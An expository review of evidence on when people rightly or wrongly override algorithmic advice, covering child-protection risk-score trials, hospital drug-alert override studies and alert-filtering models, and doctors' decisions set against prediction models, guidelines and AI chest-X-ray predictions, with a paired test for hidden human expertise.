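Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who decided which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score along with the usual records. With the score, foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

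This result doesn't contradict the Colorado one, because the benefit of acting depends on the action. Another investigation might reduce child A's risk only from 30% to 28%, while foster care or intensive support might reduce it to 10%. A would then rank above B on benefit as well as risk, so a supervisor who followed the score would help the child with more to gain. The same departure from the ranking could therefore be sensible for a team deciding whom to visit but a mistake for a supervisor deciding who gets services.

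The two trials also measured success differently. Grimon and Mills found no clear change in new reports, even though hospital visits suggested less harm. They consider reports a noisy measure because whether someone files one depends on who sees the child. In Northampton, some of the fall in reports may have come from the additional placements, since a child in foster care no longer lives with the adults named in the earlier report. A count of reports also leaves out any harm that the separation causes.

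Haim and Vaithianathan found a third pattern in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams there could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk ones. The effect faded over time, so a system trained on the first few months of decisions would learn a closer link between scores and investigations than one trained on later decisions.

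### What workers said in Douglas County

In a separate trial in Douglas County, Colorado, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman randomly gave some teams access to a similar score. Researchers could listen to teams' reasons. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, but no less likely to close low-risk ones. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial lacked the statistical power to show whether children were safer, partly because of the pandemic.

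Wildeman and his colleagues also analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 referrals, some with a score and some without. The teams had instructions to review the records, discuss the report and form an initial view before opening the score, so the transcripts include their judgement from before they saw it.

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable enough to contact the colleagues handling that referral and suggest combining the two. Across all the decisions, the researchers found no significant relationship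 between the score and whether the team investigated.

Workers welcomed scores that matched their decisions and ignored those in the middle of the range, which one worker called "useless". When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually explained it away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. In four other cases, workers justified closing the report by saying that the family already had a social worker or that a parent had a referral to a drug counsellor.

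These last reasons are the most direct evidence that workers sometimes consider the benefit of acting. Like a team that passes over child A, these workers could accept that the family was at high risk and still see little point in another investigation. Convenience may also have influenced them, because state rules let workers address new concerns within an assessment that is already open.

### What stated reasons are worth as data

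The workers criticized the tool selectively. Wildeman and his colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. If the tool gives too much weight to a family's history, it does so for families the team wants to investigate too. A worker who mentions this flaw only when she disagrees with the score is probably defending a decision, so her criticism is weak evidence of why she made it.

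Some of the workers' explanations for scores were also wrong. One worker said a family's score was low because its history contained only a drink-driving charge, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. The workers had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials or didn't understand what the scores meant.

When workers explain why they disagree with a score, facts about the family are more useful than opinions about the tool. If a worker says that a mother already sees a counsellor, the agency can check this, add it to the tool's inputs and find out what happened to similar families. But if she says that the score is high because of alcohol, she is guessing about a formula she has never seen. Storing both as reasons for disagreement would mix useful information with guesses, and a menu of reason codes might hide the difference, since "score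 too high" could stand for either.

A reason is also more trustworthy if the worker gives it before seeing the score, because it can't be an excuse for disagreeing with the score. It may still be a bad reason, and the workers in Douglas County knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts don't show what later happened to the children, so they aren't enough to judge whether the workers' reasons were good. The Colorado hospital records are more helpful. When teams using the tool closed the cases of children who scored 20, those children later had only slightly more harm than average, which suggests that the teams usually had good reasons.

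Workers who decide before seeing the score may make less use of it, though. In the hospital-records trial, teams opened the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, and it seems to have influenced what they discussed. In Douglas County, teams had already formed a view when they saw the score, and they almost never changed it. Nobody has tested whether the order explains the difference. If it does, an agency that asks for a decision first will get a clearer record of its workers' judgement but less help from the tool.

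## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals: overriding as routine

A doctor ordering a drug can dismiss a computer's warning in a couple of clicks, whereas child-protection teams discuss a family together before they depart from its risk score. In most hospitals studied, doctors dismiss most warnings. Reviewers have checked samples of these overrides against patients' charts, so there is more direct evidence of how often overriding was right than there is for the bail courts. Some researchers now want to use the override records to decide which warnings to silence.

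### How the alerts work and why doctors dismiss them

When a doctor or nurse orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of rules. A rule may cover two drugs that interact, or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. If the order matches a rule, the software shows an alert, usually with advice to cancel or change the order.

The rules take little account of the individual patient. An interaction alert can appear even if the patient has taken the two drugs together for years. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), a study of intensive care, describes a patient listed as allergic to heparin, a blood thinner. When a doctor ordered potassium in salt water, the software issued an allergy alert because the heparin product also contained salt water. Doctors rarely correct such allergy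 entries, so the same false alert can return with the next order.

An alert can also be correct but irrelevant to the patient. Pharmacists in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* rated most of the alerts they checked as correct in content, but only a minority of those as relevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers judged 7.3% of alerts clinically appropriate.

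### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. The low figure is doubtful because it comes from a hospital study by Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) whose abstract gives 73% for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts combined. In most of the studies, reviewers used published guidelines and the patient's chart to judge whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. The ranges below come from the individual studies in the review.

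| Subject of the alert | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Weak kidneys | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drugs risky for older people | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors are usually right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. Whether they are right to override other types depends heavily on the hospital, its rules and the reviewers' criteria. Reviewers within a study nearly always agreed, but this shows only that they applied the criteria consistently. The 0% figure for interaction alerts is an outlier based on 15 overrides.

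Newer studies show no general improvement. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that users overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts.

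Clinicians can be less likely to override alerts based on more specific facts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, 60% for patients who had used such painkillers before and 4% for the rest, which suggests that they were relying on the patient's history.

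### One study of interaction alerts in detail

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The organisation that ran the practices had already removed many unhelpful rules from its alert software, which divided drug interactions into three levels. At level 1, for life-threatening interactions, the prescriber had to stop one of the drugs. At level 2, for interactions likely to cause serious injury, the prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a menu. Level 3 alerts appeared without interrupting the prescriber.

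From 2009 to 2011, the software produced 24,849 interaction alerts, and prescribers overrode 14,966 of them (60%). Among prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts, the researchers picked the 62 with the highest override rates and randomly sampled eight overrides from each, for a total of 496.

A doctor and a pharmacist first screened the drug combinations against reference databases. They judged an override inappropriate if the combination carried one of a list of dangers, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. By this standard, 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) were appropriate. A pharmacist then read the charts for those 338 to see whether they supported the prescriber's stated reason, for example whether the patient had received a promised blood test. The charts supported the reason in 214 cases, so 43% of all the overrides passed both checks.

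The 68.2% figure comes from the most frequent overriders and may be too low for prescribers in general. If 60 of every 100 alerts are useless, a prescriber who overrides all 100 is right in 60% of those overrides. One who reads the alerts and overrides 55 useless ones and 5 useful ones is right in 92%. The sample also includes eight cases from each person, so someone with 20 overrides counts as much as someone with 200.

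A study of kidney alerts in the same practices suggests that this bias may be small. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) judged 28% of overrides appropriate among the 25 most frequent overriders and 32% among a comparison group. But the comparison group overrode 79% of its alerts, so few of its doctors were selective about which alerts they overrode. The difference was much larger for metformin, a diabetes drug, with 21% of overrides appropriate among the doctors who overrode most often and 54% among the other doctors.

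Neither study reviewed the alerts that prescribers accepted, so these figures would leave out a patient who went without a useful drug because of a pointless warning.

### Harm after overrides

Five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five found more harm after inappropriate ones. One intensive care study found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. In a study of dose alerts, the figures were 5.0 and 1.3.

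These differences support the reviewers' judgements, but they don't show how much harm the overrides caused. Many of the injuries could have had other causes, and doctors may take more risks with patients who are already very ill. Serious illness could also explain why patients in the first study stayed in intensive care about two days longer after an inappropriate override. Injuries seem to be rare. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in which researchers identified 7 drug injuries.

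Hospitals lack outcomes for the alerts that doctors accept, which is the reverse of the problem in bail courts. When a doctor overrides an alert, the patient usually takes the drug and the chart shows what followed. If the doctor cancels the order instead, nobody learns whether the drug would have caused harm. A hospital can therefore count the injuries that followed overrides, but it can't directly count the injuries its alerts prevented.

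### How much of it is habit

People tend to stop responding to a signal that is usually false. Hospital researchers often call this habituation "alert fatigue". Programmers can develop something similar when a software agent keeps asking for approval.

The figures in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* show how such a habit could work well on most alerts and still be dangerous. Of every 100 alerts, about 7 were appropriate. Doctors responded wrongly to 6 of the 100, and almost two-thirds of those wrong responses were to appropriate alerts. Doctors therefore mishandled roughly 4 of the 7 appropriate alerts but only about 2 of the 93 inappropriate ones. The 2023 allergy records also suggest habit, because users overrode 98.5% of warnings about life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones.

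Other evidence suggests that doctors pay some attention to alerts. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied a Korean emergency department where alerts appeared as messages within the order form. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Trainees overrode more often than senior doctors, so expertise is unlikely to be the main reason for overriding there.

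At another hospital, doctors had to ask a pharmacist for a password before they could override certain interaction alerts. *Drug Interaction Alerts Overload?* reports that doctors still overrode these alerts at a high rate. A doctor who phones a pharmacist has at least thought about the order, so those overrides can't all have been automatic.

### Reasons chosen from a menu

Many systems ask prescribers why they are overriding an alert, but the reason they give doesn't always match what they do next. The most common reason in the study by Slight and colleagues was "will monitor as recommended". Among the appropriate overrides with this reason, the prescriber carried out the monitoring in only 43 of 121 cases. Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. Those who didn't follow through may have forgotten, or may have picked whichever option let them continue.

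Prescribers who give no reason for an override may still have had one. In 80 cases, prescribers chose "other" and wrote nothing, but the chart contained a possible justification in 70 of them. An algorithm that learned from the menu choices would rate an override justified by a promise the prescriber didn't keep above a sound override with no explanation.

The menus of override reasons are part of the problem. AHRQ PSNet's *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019) describes a study that found 177 different reasons at 10 clinical sites. According to the study's abstract, some were unrelated to drug interactions, and many committed the clinician to a later action that the alert did not help carry out.

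Of the reasons clinicians can give for an override, "inaccurate warning" should be the most useful for finding bad alerts. In the 2018 intensive care study, only 22 of 493 clinicians chose it, and it accounted for 1% of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked 93 of the overrides given this reason and agreed with 40 of 48 for allergy alerts and 21 of 30 for dose alerts, but none of the 15 for interaction alerts. The disagreement over interactions may be partly about what "inaccurate" means. A doctor who is already monitoring a patient's heart may call a heart rhythm warning inaccurate because she considers the danger under control, while the reviewers counted a warning as accurate if the drug combination could cause any harm.

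Free-text override comments can be more informative. Extract Systems' *Identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*, a software company's summary of research at Partners HealthCare, reports that 62 of 120 alert rules with override comments were broken. A program that sorted the comments by their wording was good at finding the broken rules, but ranking the rules by how often people commented on them was worse than ordering them at random.

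### Why the override rate is a poor measure

A hospital can't reliably judge its alerts by the override rate alone, which the software records automatically, because very different situations can produce the same rate. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts, heeds the 20 that deserve attention, and overrides the other 80. If the hospital removes 60 of the useless alerts, she overrides 20 of the remaining 40, so her rate falls from 80% to 50%. Her rate also falls to 50% if the hospital changes nothing but she stops reading the alerts and accepts half of them at random. She then misses about 10 real warnings and cancels or changes about 40 good prescriptions.

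A colleague who overrides all 100 alerts without reading them has an override rate of 100%. He looks only slightly worse than she did when she handled every alert correctly, although he misses all 20 real warnings.

Doctors can be right to override most alerts. If only 7.3% of alerts are appropriate, a doctor who never makes a mistake will override nearly 93%. The 2018 intensive care study cites expert advice that doctors should accept at least 60% of alerts, but notes that this target is based on opinion. If most of a hospital's alerts are inappropriate, its doctors could meet the target only by accepting some inappropriate ones.

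Override rates can be misleading. In one hospital's intensive care units, according to figures listed in the review by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 97% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 88% of the sampled overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode only 2% of alerts about drugs risky for older people, but reviewers judged just 14% of those overrides appropriate, though there were few to review. A manager who looked only at override rates would have worried about the kidney alerts, even though a larger share of the overrides in the other group were judged inappropriate.

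### Filters that learn from overrides

Several research groups have trained models to predict which alerts users will override, so that the software can hide them. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of AI methods for improving hospital alerts. In the studies that measured the number of alerts, the methods reduced it by 14% to 90%. Only two of the ten systems were in use, and no team had tested its model on another hospital's data.

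The largest study in that review, by Liu and colleagues, used almost 3.5 million alerts from an American university hospital. The researchers required their models to keep at least 99% of the alerts that users had accepted, and the best model could still hide 54% of all alerts. Based on the published percentages, users would have accepted about 3,000 of the hidden alerts and overridden the other 1.9 million or so. The 99% requirement doesn't protect any of the overridden alerts, even those that users were wrong to override.

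Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained a model on 6,453 prescriptions from a Taiwanese hospital to predict how each doctor would respond to an alert. Its inputs included the doctor's identity, the department, the diagnosis and the drug. They propose hiding an alert, or showing it without interrupting, if the doctor would probably reject it. Each doctor would receive a weekly email listing the alerts. At the reported accuracy, this filter would hide about 13% of the alerts that doctors would have accepted.

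Personal filters are also risky because a doctor who overrides every alert without reading it will train her filter to show her none, so the most careless prescribers will get the fewest warnings. Cho and colleagues instead recommend working with the small group of frequent overriders to improve their prescribing. The weekly email might catch some mistakes, but by then a patient may have taken the drug for days.

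Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used override data more cautiously. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a model trained on almost 3 million alerts of many kinds, of which users accepted 12.3%. It predicted the response correctly 91% of the time, slightly better than the 88% achieved by assuming that users would override every alert. The model recognised only 44% of the alerts that users accepted, so using its predictions as a filter would have hidden more than half of them.

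Instead, the researchers used the model to suggest changes to the rules, which people then assessed. The model found, for example, that users tended to reject reminders about breast cancer screening for patients in hospice care. Excluding those patients makes medical sense regardless of how users respond to the reminders. VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) reports that 96 of 1,727 suggestions matched either changes that staff later made by hand or what clinicians described as best practice. Those 96 would have removed 9.3% of the alerts, far less than the 54% in the other American study, but each change has a medical reason.

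Another approach is to train a model to find prescribing errors instead of predicting how clinicians will respond to alerts. Graafsma and colleagues describe MedAware, a commercial system that an Israeli hospital used alongside its older software. The older software produced alerts for 37.1% of prescriptions, and MedAware for 0.4%. Of MedAware's alerts, 85% were clinically relevant, compared with 16% of the older software's, and 43% led to a change, compared with 5.3%.

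*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* says that MedAware caused over eight times as many prescribing changes as the older software, which is true per alert. Per 1,000 prescriptions, however, the percentages imply about 20 changes from the older software and fewer than 2 from MedAware. Many of the 20 may have been trivial, and MedAware also found problems that arose after the prescription, which the older software didn't check for. But a hospital that replaced its old alerts could lose useful warnings, even though the new alerts were much better.

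### What an expert review changes

Suppose a hospital's software shows 1,000 alerts. Doctors accept 100, all of which deserve attention, and override 900, 600 of them appropriately and 300 inappropriately. A filter that silences whatever doctors usually override would, in the extreme case, silence all 900. It would remove 600 useless interruptions, but also 300 of the 400 useful warnings. The override rate would fall from 90% to zero, which would look like an improvement, because doctors would accept every alert that remained.

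The immediate harm would be smaller than this suggests, because doctors were already overriding the 300 warnings. But the hospital would lose the chance for doctors to notice those warnings once the 600 useless alerts were gone.

Now suppose experts review a random sample of 50 overrides for each of three types of alert, and find that nearly all the type A overrides are appropriate. If they had checked every override, they would have judged 480 of 500 appropriate for type A, 100 of 250 for type B, and 20 of 150 for type C. Assume that all 100 accepted alerts were type B or C. The hospital silences only type A.

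| | No filter | Filter trained on overrides | Filter based on expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Useless alerts shown | 600 | 0 | 120 |
| Useful warnings shown | 400 | 100 | 380 |
| Override rate if doctors respond as before | 90% | 0% | 80% |

The expert review removes 480 useless alerts and loses 20 useful warnings, while the other filter loses 300. But the override rate barely falls under expert review, so a manager who judged the two filters by that rate would choose the worse one.

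A sample of 50 is small, though. If the experts find 2 inappropriate overrides among the 50 for type A, the true share could plausibly be as high as 14%, which would mean 70 lost warnings instead of 20. The hospital needs larger samples for alert types where a missed warning could be fatal. It should also keep showing a few of the silenced alerts at random, or it will collect no new evidence about them.

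Experts also disagree about which alerts are safe to turn off. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, showed 24 common interaction alerts to 18 doctors and 6 pharmacists at a Dutch hospital. At most 13 of the 24 respondents agreed on turning off any one alert throughout the hospital. Respondents were more willing to turn off alerts that doctors overrode more often, so their opinions may partly reflect the habits they were supposed to check. Some wanted to turn off an alert because it was "well known", but a new doctor might not know it.

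Sometimes rewriting a rule is better than turning it off. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* proposes 14 refinements and advises turning off only four alerts. The researchers expected these changes to remove 32% of the irrelevant alerts.

The best evidence that carefully turning off some alerts can make patients safer comes from a randomised trial in intensive care by Bakker and colleagues, which Graafsma and colleagues describe. The hospitals left on only the drug-interaction alerts judged relevant to intensive care, and the number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%.

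## Doctors against predictions and guidelines: testing for knowledge the algorithm lacks

Reviewers who check overridden drug alerts against patients' charts can credit doctors only for reasons recorded in the charts. Doctors may also know things nobody wrote down, such as how ill a patient looks. Researchers have looked for this knowledge by comparing doctors' decisions with what later happened to their patients, and a team from MIT and Yale has devised a statistical test for it. Some of the doctors studied never saw a prediction, so they couldn't override one, but their decisions can still show what they knew.

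### Heart-attack tests and a prediction no doctor saw

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors had to decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery, commonly called a heart attack. They could order a stress test, which makes the heart work harder while staff monitor it, or catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries. Both are expensive, and catheterization can cause a stroke or kidney failure, but a missed blockage can kill the patient.

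The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment for a blockage, using 16,405 facts from each patient's records. They did this years after the doctors had made their decisions, so none of those decisions were overrides. They used the model to sort patients by risk, then checked what had happened to each group rather than assuming that the model was right.

Doctors tested many patients who had little to gain. Testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with $46,000 among the fifth with the highest. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests weren't worth doing if a year of life is worth $150,000.

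Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, but it is harder to show that this was a mistake because there are no test results for these patients. If the model's predictions were right, testing them would have found about 2,700 more blockages, ten times as many as doctors had found in the same sample. The researchers considered this implausible and inferred that doctors must have noticed something reassuring about many of these patients.

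The doctors were reassured partly by the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that was not in the model's data. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients, which is good evidence that the doctors had private information.

That information didn't justify all the missed tests, though. Common clinical rules suggest considering a test when a patient's chance of death or a serious heart problem within 30 days is above 2%. In the two highest of ten risk groups, 8.3% of untested patients died or had such a problem. Frailty doesn't seem to explain all these missed tests. Doctors who recognised the danger but thought a patient too frail for treatment would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Among the highest-risk untested patients who didn't get an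 ECG, the rate was 4.3%, still above the threshold.

Testing rates also varied by shift, depending on who was working. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the highest rates were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of roughly a third. For patients in general, arriving on such a shift made no detectable difference.

Payment for each test could explain why doctors test too many people, but not why they also miss the patients who most need testing. The researchers think doctors use too simple a picture of risk. The model that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 facts, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors weighed the 49 facts fairly well, but gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. A system trained to copy their decisions from the same records would also overemphasise chest pain, and it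 would not learn what the doctors saw in the ECGs.

### Blood thinners and a guideline doctors knew

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents about two-thirds of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. Researchers developed the CHADS2 score to help doctors choose whom to treat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. Since 2006, American guidelines have used the score to recommend treatment.

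In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) followed nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the American health system for veterans. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score. Before that, doctors treated about half of their patients, almost regardless of the score. Afterwards, prescription rates fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring ones, but the doctors still went against the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

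These later departures are close to true overrides because the doctor knew the rule. But no software displayed a recommendation, and a doctor who mentioned the score once may not have calculated it for every patient.

To find out whether the doctors knew better than the guideline, the researchers used data from eight randomised trials of blood thinners to estimate how much different kinds of patients benefit, accounting for facts the score leaves out. Warfarin cut the risk of a stroke by about 4 percentage points for patients who benefited little and 10 points for those who benefited a lot. The score captured about two-thirds of this variation. If doctors were departing from the guideline because they could recognise patients with unusually large or small benefits, their decisions should have tracked the remaining third of the variation, but they hardly did.

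Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the doctors allocated warfarin about as well as a random rule. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 18% more strokes for each bleed caused. A better guideline that used the additional facts from the trials would have prevented 24% more, and making every doctor aware of the existing guideline would have prevented 1% more.

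The doctors might have been responding to something the trials didn't measure. The researchers checked for facts that predict falls, bleeding or forgotten tablets, and these explained very little of the doctors' choices. But the trials provided no clear evidence about which patients bleed more on warfarin, a risk doctors commonly cite for withholding it. If doctors can foresee bleeding from a patient's frailty, the comparison underrates their decisions. Some patients also refuse the drug, which can look like the doctor departing from the guideline.

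### Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which doctors did see the prediction. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI system's estimated probability of disease, and some with both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest specialists, who had seen the X-rays and the histories.

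The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but it lacked useful information that they had from patients' clinical histories. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Seeing the AI's prediction narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. Predictions that gave a disease a very low probability made the radiologists more accurate, while uncertain predictions made them less accurate. The radiologists' disagreements with the AI aren't strictly overrides either, because the AI gave probabilities rather than recommendations.

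The researchers describe how radiologists combined the two opinions with a formula based on odds, meaning the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if not. Someone who combined the opinions correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the evidence the AI added to what she already knew. The radiologists' behaviour fitted b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both were based on the same X-ray.

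Suppose 20% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it. The AI detects the same shadow and also predicts 50%. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 50%. But because 20% of patients have the disease, a prediction of 50% looks like evidence that quadruples the odds. If she counted that evidence in full, she would move to 80%. With the weights from the experiment, she moves to 59%.

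For another patient, she again estimates 50%, but the AI has found a reassuring sign that she missed, which should divide the odds by 20 and lower her estimate to 5%. With the same weights, she lowers it only to 31%. She therefore gives little weight to new evidence, even though she reacts to evidence she has already counted.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, a hospital should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They also find that it would be worth showing radiologists the prediction in many more cases if radiologists learned to combine it correctly with their own judgment.

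### Recent trials of AI advice

Other studies of people working with AI also give mixed results. An article in Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. People and AI together did better than people alone if the people were already better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone if the AI was better. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did not beat the AI alone, or whichever of the two was better alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, reports that AI tools sometimes improve doctors' decisions and sometimes don't.

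Most of these tools now give explicit advice, so a doctor who rejects it is overriding a recommendation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations, so they knew which advice the doctors should reject. Hospitals usually don't know this.

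Patel, who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, says wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points among doctors with such training. Some of that loss may not be automation bias. The other doctors received ChatGPT's unaltered advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the missing benefit of good advice. Still, a log of these doctors' acceptances would include many wrong diagnoses.

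Trials with written cases can't show whether patients do better. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a large randomised trial that followed real patients. A generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician decides, so short-term outcomes may not show which advice was worth following.

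### A paired test for outside knowledge

A doctor can have information the algorithm lacks and still make worse decisions overall, so comparing their accuracy can't show whether she has such information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that depends on two facts. The algorithm has a precise measurement of one, while the expert sees both but judges each only as high or low. The algorithm may predict better even though only the expert has information about the second fact.

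Their test compares pairs of patients whose recorded facts are identical. Any algorithm that uses only those facts must give both patients the same prediction. A pair is informative if doctors admitted one patient to hospital and sent the other home, and only one turned out to be seriously ill. It counts as a match if the doctors admitted the patient who was ill.

If the doctors know nothing beyond the recorded facts, each informative pair has a one-half chance of being a match. Among 100 such pairs we would expect 50 matches, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. Sixty-five matches would be three standard deviations above 50, and chance alone would produce 65 or more in only about 2 of every 1,000 samples of this size.

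The null hypothesis is Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, meaning that the doctor's decision Ŷ provides no information about the outcome Y beyond the recorded facts X. The researchers' own procedure randomly swaps the two decisions within pairs to create 1,000 shuffled datasets, then counts how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. Swapping changes the number of mistakes only in the informative pairs, so the procedure amounts to the same comparison.

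The test requires an outcome for both patients in a pair, so it can't be used for bail decisions, where the outcomes of detained defendants are missing.

For the test to work, the decision also must not change the recorded outcome. If hospital treatment saves the sicker patient, she may look as though she never needed admission, which hides the doctors' knowledge. If staff look for an illness only in people they have admitted, the doctors will seem to have known more than they did.

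### Emergency patients with bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The usual algorithm for such patients is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

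Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 44 were informative, and 42 of those were matches. Chance would have produced about 22, six standard deviations fewer. With 1,808 pairs, 265 of them similar rather than identical, there were 66 matches and 4 mismatches. The doctors clearly distinguished between patients whom the score could not tell apart. They may have asked about blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out.

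However, the outcomes depend partly on the decisions. Urgent procedures happen only in hospital, so a patient who had one after admission might, if sent home, have recovered without a recorded bad outcome. This problem is smaller because emergency doctors decide on admission and a different specialist usually decides on the procedure. The result would miss the usual standard of statistical significance only if at least 34 of the 42 matches were false, which seems unlikely.

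Despite their extra knowledge, the doctors did not do obviously better than the score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with bad outcomes who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score: admit at 1 or more | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Score: admit at 2 or more (the guideline) | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score: admit at 8 or more | 40% | 79% | 73% |

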